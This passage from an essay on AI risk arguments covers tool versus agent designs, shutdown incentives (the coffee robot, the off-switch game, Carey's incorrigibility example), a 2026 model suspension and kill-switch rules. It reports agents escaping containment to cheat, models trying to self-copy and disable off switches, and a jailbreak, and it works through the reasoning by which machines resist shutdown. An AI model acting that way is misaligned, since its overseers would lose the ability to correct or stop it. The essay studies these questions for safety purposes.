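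Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its own experiments learns more from each one than a system that is limited to the data people give it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also always choose to only give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

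This last step is valid only if safety requires no trade-offs. An agent that could act as a mere adviser might not do so when its owner wants it to. The argument about learning also relies on a very broad idea of action. Many of Branwen's examples are programs that choose which part of an image to examine, or which training examples to study next. These choices make a program better at its job, but they do not give it a goal in the outside world. The argument about speed doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns the step Karnofsky wanted to leave to people.

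### Three routes to an agent

The most careful reply to Drexler is in the third chapter of Carlsmith's 2021 report. Carlsmith first describes the kind of agent that would be dangerous, which he calls an APS system (advanced, planning and strategically aware). It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. And that model is good enough for it to predict what would happen if it gained more computing power or stopped people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it is not an APS system.

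Before arguing that people will build APS systems, Carlsmith gives reasons they might not, drawing heavily on an unpublished list by Garfinkel. Many tasks, such as translation or classifying proteins, do not seem to need planning. Specialisation often helps, as it does among factory workers, and a specialised system may have little use for a broad understanding of its situation. The danger of APS systems is another reason to prefer other designs. Carlsmith adds that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task will require. The self-driving cars of 2021 managed with very little general grasp of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it.

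Carlsmith nevertheless thought there would probably be strong incentives to build APS systems, for three reasons. He gave the most weight to the systems' usefulness. Starting a company, running experiments and winning an election all involve predicting the results of different actions and choosing between them, often with little room for trial and error. He wrote that he would be substantially comforted if this reason turned out to be false.

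Available training methods may also favour agents, even for tasks that do not need them. Developers lack training data for most useful tasks, so the cheapest solution may be to train one system that understands the world broadly and learns new tasks quickly, then adapt it to each job. Carlsmith counts this as an incentive to build agents. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, he writes, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants one.

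Finally, planning may emerge as a by-product of training. A system that developers train only to predict text might become good at prediction by making plans internally, and the developers might be unable to tell. This is the most speculative of the three routes, but it is the only one by which a company trying to build a tool could end up with an agent.

Carlsmith also questions whether a collection of services is an alternative to an agent. In an example that Garfinkel suggested, a company automates the strategic work of its chief executive. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four has the goal of making the company rich, but the company designed them to form an agent that does. Specialising the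 parts has the advantage of making it easier to inspect each one and to put a person between them, but the system as a whole still plans.

### One research project, organised twice

Drexler used cancer research as his test case. One warning was that a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that nobody would treat cancer research as one task.

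Suppose a laboratory wants a drug for a tumour. If it uses services, one program reads the literature and lists proteins a drug might attack. A scientist picks one. Another program designs molecules, a third predicts which are poisonous, and a fourth plans an experiment. The scientist approves the plan and the cost, the laboratory runs the experiment, and another program analyses the results and proposes the next round. If the laboratory uses an agent, the scientist gives it the goal, a budget and access to the equipment, and the agent makes all the decisions from there.

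People have to stay involved at several points in either case. Someone has to decide which disease to work on and how much to spend. Drexler notes that law and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of treatment. He considers this oversight part of the task, and thinks AI could help by describing each plan's likely effects on people.

How much the scientist's involvement slows the work depends on the kind of research. In an invented example, an experiment on living cells takes thirty days, and the scientist needs two more to study the results and approve the next one. The approval makes each round about 7% longer, and few laboratories would give up control to save that time. But if each experiment runs on a computer and takes two hours, and approval takes six, each round takes eight hours where an agent would need two. If the computers become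 ten times faster, the agent needs twelve minutes and the supervised project still needs more than six hours, about thirty times as long.

Real research varies in the same way. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate solution in mathematics or program search takes almost no time or money, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik envisages biomedical research in which AI continuously reviews the hypotheses as results come in, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue, an arrangement close to Drexler's picture.

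Requiring human approval slows AI research more than other work, because much of the research consists of computer experiments. Drexler argued that people slow the research down by taking part in it, but can set its aims and monitor it without delaying it. He thought it acceptable for people to stop taking part, because basic AI research need not have direct effects on the world. But the Hugging Face hack shows that AI agents can escape containment before anyone has released a product.

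One way of organising the project can also turn into the other. Once a laboratory has connected its services, it can make them into something like an agent by removing the step where the scientist approves the plan. It might do so gradually, as the scientist gets used to good proposals and reads them less carefully.

### What customers bought

By 2026, leading developers were selling agents that work on a task for hours, writing and running software and using other programs. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say companies make AI agentic because it is good business and users want it. They are hardly neutral, but here they are describing what companies openly do.

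Companies make these agents in a way that resembles Carlsmith's second route. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), explains that developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which gives it most of its knowledge of the world. Then they train it by trial and error, partly on tasks that involve using software and dealing with people. The first stage trains the model to predict, which Branwen associated with tools, and developers then turn it into an agent because agents can do more.

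This has answered the commercial part of the objection. Customers did not find tools good enough, and companies built agents even though agents might be riskier. Drexler also expected broad abilities to come from coordinating many narrower systems, whereas companies now sell single models that can translate, write programs and plan experiments. He could fairly reply that these products are not the agents he argued against, because customers give them limited tasks and a separate development process improves them.

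Sales figures cannot show whether agents will seek power. An agent that spends six hours repairing a program and then stops has made and carried out a plan, but it may have no goal that outlasts the repair. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, since it includes systems that plan towards a goal only when somebody gives them a task. Anyone arguing that useful agents will be dangerous still has to show that their goals will go wrong and that they will pursue those goals at people's expense.

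Bengio thinks there are already signs of this. In the incidents of 2026, agents broke out of containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He hypothesizes that training by trial and error produces systems that search for whatever earns a reward, and that instrumental convergence then applies to them. Cheating on a task is very different from trying to take power from people, but an agent that breaks out of its sandbox to cheat has crossed a boundary that its developers were relying on.

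### A scientist without goals

The advice in Drexler's proposal still has supporters, though his forecast has not held up. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that the leading companies are building general agents, but argue that they should instead build what the paper calls "Scientist AI". This system would consist of a model that produces theories to explain what it observes and a program that uses those theories to answer questions. It would give its answers as probabilities, and its training would reward accurate explanation rather than pleasing people or getting things done.

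A very good forecaster could still influence the world through its forecasts. If it predicts that a candidate will lose, people may stop voting for that candidate, and the prediction comes true. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the AI what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no effect. They would also train it on an objective that has a single best solution and does not depend on its interactions with the real world. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution, making it both safer and more accurate. The obvious worry is Carlsmith's third route, in which a system might learn to plan because planning helps it explain things. These design choices are meant to prevent that, but only experience with very capable systems can show whether they do.

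Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI. It could help human researchers, for example by designing experiments, so the cancer laboratory would not need an agent. It could help people build superintelligent systems more safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that companies build anyway, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

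The guardrail is a better answer to Branwen than Karnofsky's tool was, because a machine does the checking and can keep up with the agent. Relying on it also means giving up the hope that agents are unnecessary. Bengio founded LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, to build such a system. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that it has since produced a formal safety case for an AI that monitors and blocks other models.

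Someone still has to decide how much risk the guardrail should allow. If the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of harm per action, agents that take ten million actions a day could stay within it and still cause ten harmful events daily. A much stricter limit would block more of the work customers pay for, which would give the company selling the agent a reason to relax it.

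## Why not just turn it off?

Even if companies build agents and give some of them bad goals, people could still switch them off. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this objection in 2016 when asked about AI causing human extinction. "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" he replied, and he asked whether they wouldn't then turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats the remark as part of a wider "checkpoints" argument that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, keep it away from weapons, and shut it down if those measures fail.

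Schmidt's answer works only if people notice the danger in time, they are able to stop the machine, and whoever is in charge wants to stop it. Only the last condition concerns incentives. A machine that nobody can stop is dangerous even if its owners are responsible, and an off switch doesn't help if the owners would rather leave the machine running. Whether people notice in time depends mostly on how visible the early failures are, which is more a matter of testing than of switches.

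### The coffee robot

The standard argument that a machine might resist being turned off uses Russell's example of a robot delivering coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering it and 0 otherwise, and there is a chance *q* that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Its expected reward is 1 − *q* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first, assuming that disabling it carries no penalty. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore disable the switch, however small *q* is.

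In the version Russell gave in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the robot instead has a button that switches off the human, and the same calculation leads it to press the button.

Zador questioned whether attacking people would be a robot's best way to avoid being switched off. He argued that an attack is risky unless the robot is omnipotent, because people may retaliate, and that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

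Zador's point about retaliation fits into the calculation. If disabling the switch carries a chance *r* that people will stop the robot for good, disabling it yields 1 − *r*, and the robot should leave the switch alone whenever *r* exceeds *q*. This deterrent probably applies to most machines today, but it works only while people are strong enough to retaliate, so it weakens as the machine becomes more capable.

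### LeCun's five ways to stop it

LeCun answered Russell with a list of five protections. The coffee robot is a convenient way to test them.

His first objection was that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is correct, and a good argument for giving machines small tasks that end. But it doesn't help with goals that never finish. Another participant in the debate had given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. That AI would always have more to gain by staying on.

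The second was to put "safeguard terms" in the objective. In the coffee example, this means subtracting a penalty *c* if the robot disables its switch. Disabling the switch then yields 1 − *c* and leaving it alone yields 1 − *q*, so the penalty works if *c* is greater than *q*. LeCun is right that a simple term can reverse the result. If there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off, a penalty of 0.02 is enough.

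The penalty is hard to set. The chance *q* is highest when people have become alarmed and are on their way to the switch, and the penalty then has to be nearly as large as the value of the whole task. But a penalty made enormous to be safe can also deter harmless behaviour. If the penalty is 1,000 points and an ordinary trip to the kitchen has a 0.2% chance of damaging the switch by accident, the expected penalty for the trip is 2 points. The coffee is worth only 1, so the robot stays where it is.

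The penalty also covers only the actions its designers thought of. A robot that loses points for disabling the switch can still collect the full reward if it locks the kitchen door or persuades its owner that nothing is wrong. The designers can penalize these tricks too, but they have to anticipate each one before the robot finds it.

LeCun's third protection was meant to address this problem by letting people add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. But for a robot whose objective is to deliver coffee, having that objective changed is much like being switched off. If the new objective is to make tea, the robot won't deliver the coffee, so its current objective gives it the same reason to block the change as to prevent being switched off. The protection therefore works only if the robot accepts updates, and why it would accept them still needs explaining.

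LeCun's fourth point was that even a superintelligent machine is limited by physics, and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack. A virus is much less intelligent than a person, he noted, but it can still kill one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for its energy and computer chips, so it would have reason to preserve humanity, at least until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into infrastructure and leave copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

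This reply is convincing for a superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, but less so for the systems that would come before it. The largest models run in big data centres, where people can cut the power, and a stolen copy would need a lot of hardware to run. Stopping these models may still take some effort. Semafor reported in 2026 that people had already caught AI models trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the off switch.

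The last protection LeCun proposed was a second machine, designed only to neutralise the first. He wrote that with similar computing resources it would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bengio read Russell's replies as suggesting that defensive machines could make things worse, because they would have weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems and not over people.

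A machine built to stop rogue machines still has to be at least as well equipped as they are. A company that puts most of its computing power into its best product, and a little into watching it, does not meet LeCun's condition of similar resources. The specialised machine also has the original problem. If its reward comes from stopping rogue machines, it cannot earn that reward while switched off, so somebody has to make sure that it accepts its own off switch.

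The debate also covered whether one AI can reliably judge another. LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives for the systems people worried about, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one program produces fake images, for example, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that these judges tend to be biased, and that the judge has to keep learning too, because a program trained against a fixed judge ends up producing one kind of output that the judge accepts. Bengio later proposed an AI guardrail that resembles LeCun's idea of using a second AI, so he evidently thought the problem might be solvable.

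LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had the beginnings of a design for one, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels." Companies now sell autonomous systems, so the five items on his list have to work in practice. Some probably do for present models, but none makes a capable machine indifferent to being switched off.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

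Russell's own solution was to change the robot's goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analysed a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is.

The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*, which may be positive or negative. Only the person knows *U*. The robot has three options. It can act without asking the person, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for them to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

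A rational person will allow the action if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0. The robot has to decide using averages, written E. Waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] to it. Without the person, the best it can do is the larger of E[*U*] and 0. The benefit of leaving the switch in the person's hands is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

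This benefit can never be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0 in every case, so its average is at least as large as both of theirs. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, the benefit is greater than zero, and the robot has a reason of its own to keep the switch working.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, which yields 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by waiting, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

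The coffee robot behaves differently because it learns nothing from the person's decision. In the off-switch game, the robot takes a person's reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. The coffee robot treats the same action as a random interruption that might stop it but has no bearing on whether coffee is a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that models the person this way never does better by waiting for the person to decide than by choosing for itself.

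### When the person makes mistakes

People do not always know what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to give the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, the person then allows the good action with probability 1 − *e*, which adds 6(1 − *e*) points, and the bad one with probability *e*, which subtracts 4*e*. Deferring yields 6 − 10*e* points, which is more than the 2 points from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4.

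The limit gets stricter as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the rule is that the robot should defer only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified but alarming if it isn't, because people most need the off switch when the robot is confidently wrong.

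Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised these assumptions as typically unrealistic and solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error. In this general solution, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes it easier to calculate when a robot would defer, but it can't guarantee that a given robot would.

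The game also assumes that the person understands the plan well enough to judge it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where information is incomplete. If the owner of a chemical plant cannot follow a change that a robot proposes, the owner's decision is close to a guess, and a robot that knows this has little reason to wait for it. Such cases will become more common as AI systems do work that few people can check.

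Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted, is that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from whether the person presses the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself.

### A fault in the part that was meant to help

An off switch is most useful when something has gone wrong with the machine, but the fault may be in the programming that makes the machine defer to people. Carey (2017) made this criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are. The off-switch game is based on this framework. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct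 it or shut it down, and compares an incorrigible AI to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them.

In Carey's example game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 90% chance that the robot has the right formula for these values. In the other 10% of cases, a programmer has got a plus or minus sign wrong, and the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54.

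A robot with the faulty formula always takes the risky action. In half of the cases where the robot has this formula, or 5% of all cases, the person loses 50 points, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The person can never gain more than 2 from the other cases, so using the robot leads to a loss on average.

Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, as the theory requires, but it assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, and both are better than the 0 it gets by shutting down. An order to stop cannot give it any information that would change its decision. In the terms of the off-switch game, *U* is never negative, so the benefit of deferring is zero.

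Carey then tried to repair the robot. If its programmers hard-code it to obey an order to shut down, the person can recommend the safe action first. A working robot takes that action and earns 1. A faulty robot tries the risky action, the person shuts it down, and the result is 0. The average is 0.9, so the robot is worth having again. But if a faulty robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the point where the switch works, it takes that route and the losses return.

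Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not work well either. A large enough reward makes a faulty robot stop, but it also makes a working one stop, so no work gets done. The programmers could instead match the reward to what the robot would have expected from continuing, but then it is nearly indifferent between the two, and trivial differences can determine what it does. It leaves the switch alone if getting around it takes slightly more effort, but gets around it if, for example, it can use the switch's parts for something else.

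Carey concluded that the theorems about deferring are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check line by line, and that would still work if programmers had made serious mistakes in the rest of the system. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same framework, but did not do so.

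Russell's answer to the wider problem was to stop building machines with fixed objectives. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He told LeCun that systems designed this way would be "minimally invasive", leaving alone any part of the world whose value they were unsure about.

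This partly answers Carey. The faulty robot in the example is uncertain about the wrong things, and broader doubt would help. But a little doubt does not help much when the robot expects a large gain from acting. If it had also allowed a 1% chance that the risky action was worth −50, and a 99% chance that it was worth 54, it would expect to gain half a point by deferring to a person who always chose correctly. It would still defer only to someone who made the wrong choice less than about 1% of the time.

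Carey had also anticipated the proposal that a machine should doubt everything. To be safe, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can compute with all possible worlds and all possible preferences, so real systems will use shortcuts, which may contain mistakes. Learning from behaviour also has limits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines cases in which a person's best action is the same for two goals. If someone takes the shorter road, they may want to save time or fuel, and a robot that sees only the choice of road can never be certain which.

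The off-switch game is still an advance on the coffee robot because it disproves the claim that any machine with a purpose must resist being switched off. LeCun could reasonably welcome that, since it gives competent designers something to aim for. But people would still have to build such a machine, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a reason why they might not build it well. A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants accepts oversight more readily but does less for its customers, and the loss grows with the number of options the robot has. A company selling AI agents therefore has a commercial reason to make them confident.

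### Who would press the switch?

In the Facebook debate, Russell used the company's news feed to discuss willingness to switch a system off. Facebook had changed the feed's objective, he noted, but the system still operated inside a corporation designed to maximise profit, and this "means we cannot switch it off."

Russell's claim is wrong if taken literally, because Facebook's engineers could have turned off the feed in an afternoon, and the software would not have resisted. But his "we" refers to everyone else. The people harmed by the feed couldn't turn it off, because that power belonged to people who earned their living from it. LeCun reasonably relied on laws and regulations to correct such incentives, but that makes the law the safeguard, rather than the ability to turn the system off.

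An owner's decision has the same form as the robot's. Suppose that a company earns $20 million a day from an AI system, and its engineers report a 1% chance that the system is secretly working against its instructions. To investigate, they would have to take it offline for two weeks, which would cost $280 million. If a disaster would cost the company $10 billion, its expected loss from leaving the system running is $100 million, so it is cheaper to leave it on. But if the same disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the system should be turned off. These figures are invented, but owners will tend to wait too long whenever most of the harm would fall on others, and turning the system off costs more as more people rely on it.

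### Nineteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, received a US government order based on export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using two leading AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers.

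The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards against misusing a model, in this case to find flaws in software. The company said that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It complied but objected that this was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that, by the same standard, no leading developer could release a new model.

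The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that officials had worked with the company on the problem for two weeks.

Schmidt could count this in his favour. A company switched off two of the world's most capable models the same day someone raised an alarm, even though this greatly inconvenienced its customers. The claim that AI is already too embedded in the economy to turn off looks wrong, at least for models that run on a company's own computers.

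But the worry was that people would misuse the models, and nobody suspected the models of pursuing goals of their own. The models had no reason to resist and no warning. The order also restricted who could use them rather than stopping them from running. And the company did not decide to turn them off. It publicly called the order a mistake and worked to restore access as soon as possible. If the government had asked for the company's opinion instead of issuing an order, the models would presumably have stayed on.

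Anthropic objected partly because it thought governments should block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, shares that concern. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he points out that an executive order of 2 June had explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials approved a broad launch in July.

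Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He fears that a president could use the same power to punish enemies or favour friends, particularly since the administration was already in a legal fight with the company. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the government had still not published the framework it now uses. The risk of such abuse matters for safety as well as fairness, because a company that believes an order is political has a motive to fight it, and a government that has misused its power may find it harder to use when the danger is real.

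### Writing the switch into the rules

Since then, a company and some members of Congress have proposed standing rules to keep AI under human control. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it develops itself. The code aims to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) described the draft as a sign of growing concern in the industry. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reported that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027.

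LeCun asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes, and Microsoft has promised the equivalent of brakes for its AI. Engineers can inspect a brake, but a model will follow a sentence in a code of conduct only if training makes it do so. Carey's example shows that a machine built to defer to people can fail to do so if part of its programming is wrong. Control is also useful only if the people who have it are willing to use it, and Microsoft would face the same losses as any other owner if it shut its system down.

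The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with both the ability to stop a model and the willingness to do it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced it in July, in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models from running and to cut off users. After a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging an order to shut down, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. The company could ask for a review but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

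The fine makes it less profitable to leave the system on, though perhaps not by enough to make the owner turn it off. In the invented example above, it would wipe out the $20 million a day that the company earns by leaving the system on. A company that made $50 million a day could pay the fine and still profit, at least until a court intervened. The bill also lets the government take the company to court, and it seems to take into account that people may depend on the system. Officials would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be ready to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

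But the bill's definitions leave gaps. It covers companies that make an AI system available to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Read literally, it would not cover a new model that a company uses only in-house, for instance to help develop the next one. It also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, and lawyers could dispute whether the test environment was still controlled once the agents had escaped it.

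## Would a misaligned system be useful enough to release?

Garfinkel doubted that people would deploy a badly misaligned system, even if they weren't being careful. He argued that a company that gave its system seriously wrong goals would usually find that it did its job badly, so nobody would want to use it.

In the 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel argued that designers would not have a working machine unless its goals were roughly right. This goes further than LeCun's remark about stupidity, in which he trusted designers to add safeguards to a machine that already worked.

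### The robot that only removes dust

Garfinkel pointed out that in machine learning, the same process shapes a system's abilities and its goals. Developers score the system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system so that it scores better. In the paperclip story, the factory owner adds the goal after the machine already has its abilities, which is how a very intelligent machine ends up with a foolish goal.

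His example is a house-cleaning robot whose developers score it only on how much dust is left in a room. The trained robot may throw out valuable objects because they are dusty, or rip open a couch cushion to reach the dust inside. It leaves the table in a mess and gets in people's way, because the score doesn't include tidiness or tact. The developers could add a rule for cushions, but a decent cleaner follows hundreds of such rules, and most people could not list the ones they expect a cleaner to follow.

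A writer in the classic tradition might call this robot capable but misaligned, while its developers would say it can't clean a house. Better motors or more computing power would only help it tear up cushions faster. To get a product, the developers would need a better way to convey what they want, such as having people watch the robot and rate its work. That is alignment research, and in this case it is also ordinary product development. Carlsmith, who thinks he first heard the example from Garfinkel, concludes that if developers can't give cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect them to have trouble making a profitable robot, rather than expect to see lots of robots killing people's cats.

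The orthogonality thesis could still be true. It is a claim about which minds are possible, including a genius that cares only about dust. We can't infer from it how often developers would produce such a mind, given that they shape abilities and goals together and can stop when they dislike the result.

Garfinkel uses the example of aeroplane windows to show that people may use only a tiny fraction of possible designs. A plane with 200 windows, each open or shut, has 2²⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and airlines fly only with the one in which every window is shut.

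### No deadline

Many people concerned about AI had pictured a deadline for solving alignment. They expected AI to become more capable every year, whatever safety researchers did, until it was capable enough to be dangerous. If researchers hadn't solved alignment by then, the world would get a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

The cleaning robot has no such deadline. Suppose good enough motors and cameras are ready in 2030, but nobody works out how to convey to a robot what a clean house is until 2040. There are then no good cleaning robots for ten years. The dust-removing version is possible the whole time, but it stays in the laboratory because nobody would buy it. If all useful abilities were like this, slow progress on alignment would delay useful AI, and companies would pay for the missing research themselves, so the case for a special effort by outsiders would be much weaker.

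But not all useful abilities depend on as many human preferences as house-cleaning does. A trading program can be excellent with a one-line objective, since its owner mostly wants it to make money. The same goes for a program that breaks into computers. Russell's news feed is another example, because ranking posts by clicks served Facebook well for years. Garfinkel's argument implies that a system has to suit whoever decides to use it, which is a weaker condition than suiting everyone it affects.

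The argument also depends on buyers noticing the fault. Everyone on board notices an open window, but the Boeing 737 MAX had a fault that passengers and most pilots could not see. Its software relied on a single sensor, and false readings from that sensor could make it force the plane into a dive. Regulators had certified the plane, and airlines were flying nearly 400 of them before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Carlsmith mentions the crashes as a powerful incentive for safety, because they directly cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion. The crashes also show that such an incentive can fail when a product works well in nearly all conditions.

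### The unhappy valley

Garfinkel acknowledged this weakness in the interview. He said there might be an "unhappy valley" between systems so badly misaligned that nobody would use them and systems aligned well enough to be safe. A system in the valley would be good enough to use, but its faults would be too subtle for its users to see.

His example was an AI that plans cities. A householder can judge a cleaning robot after an hour by looking at the room, but a city plan takes decades to show its effects, and even then people argue about whether the plan caused them. Developers who train a planning system on human ratings therefore have to ask people how good a plan looks, so the training will favour plans that look good. Some of those plans will be good, but others might save money on drains that nobody inspects, or put the worst traffic where residents are least likely to complain. The city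 would still have strong reason to adopt the system, because its plans would beat those of the human planners on every measure the city had.

The width of the valley depends on how well people can judge the work. People reject a system when they can see its faults, so the danger comes from faults that are too small to see but large enough to do serious harm. Cleaning a house leaves almost no room for such faults, because the owner can see everything that matters to them. Designing a power grid or advising a general leaves much more room, as does much of AI research, where even experts may need months to find out whether a result is sound. As AI systems take on work that few people can check, more of their work falls into the valley. Researchers would then face something like the deadline again, because they would have to learn how to judge such work before people came to rely on AI for it.

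Garfinkel could accept the whole city-planning example and still say that subtle faults do modest damage, which people eventually notice and repair. Getting from the valley to catastrophe requires a reason to think that a small error in a system's goals can produce a very large error in its behaviour. In the classic argument, that reason is instrumental convergence. A planning system with slightly wrong goals may work within the rules while people can easily replace it, but behave very differently if it ever gets the chance to make itself irreplaceable. The underlying disagreement is about whether systems trained in this way have goals of that sort.

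### What makes a dangerous system attractive?

Carlsmith accepts most of Garfinkel's argument. He writes in his 2021 report that even very incautious people will test a system extensively before they use it, and that nobody will intentionally deploy one that is already blatantly misbehaving. He worries about systems that are "at least superficially attractive" to deploy because they bring, or appear to bring, profit, social benefit or strategic advantage.

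Carlsmith calls the dangerous systems "practically PS-misaligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. The term covers any system that will seek power in unintended ways on some input it actually receives. An assistant might do excellent work for three years and still meet the definition, because in the fourth year somebody gives it control of a company's servers and it uses them to prevent its own replacement. Carlsmith's third premise is that building systems that never do this will be much harder than building systems that sometimes do it but look attractive anyway.

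Testing can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a system misbehaves on one task in 50,000, and its developers test it on 3,000. The chance that they see nothing wrong is about 94%. If customers then give it five million tasks a day, it misbehaves about a hundred times a day. An ordinary fault that caused this many failures would soon attract attention, and the company could repair it. Carlsmith is concerned about a fault that appears mainly when the system has a good chance of gaining power, a situation that developers can't easily reproduce in a laboratory.

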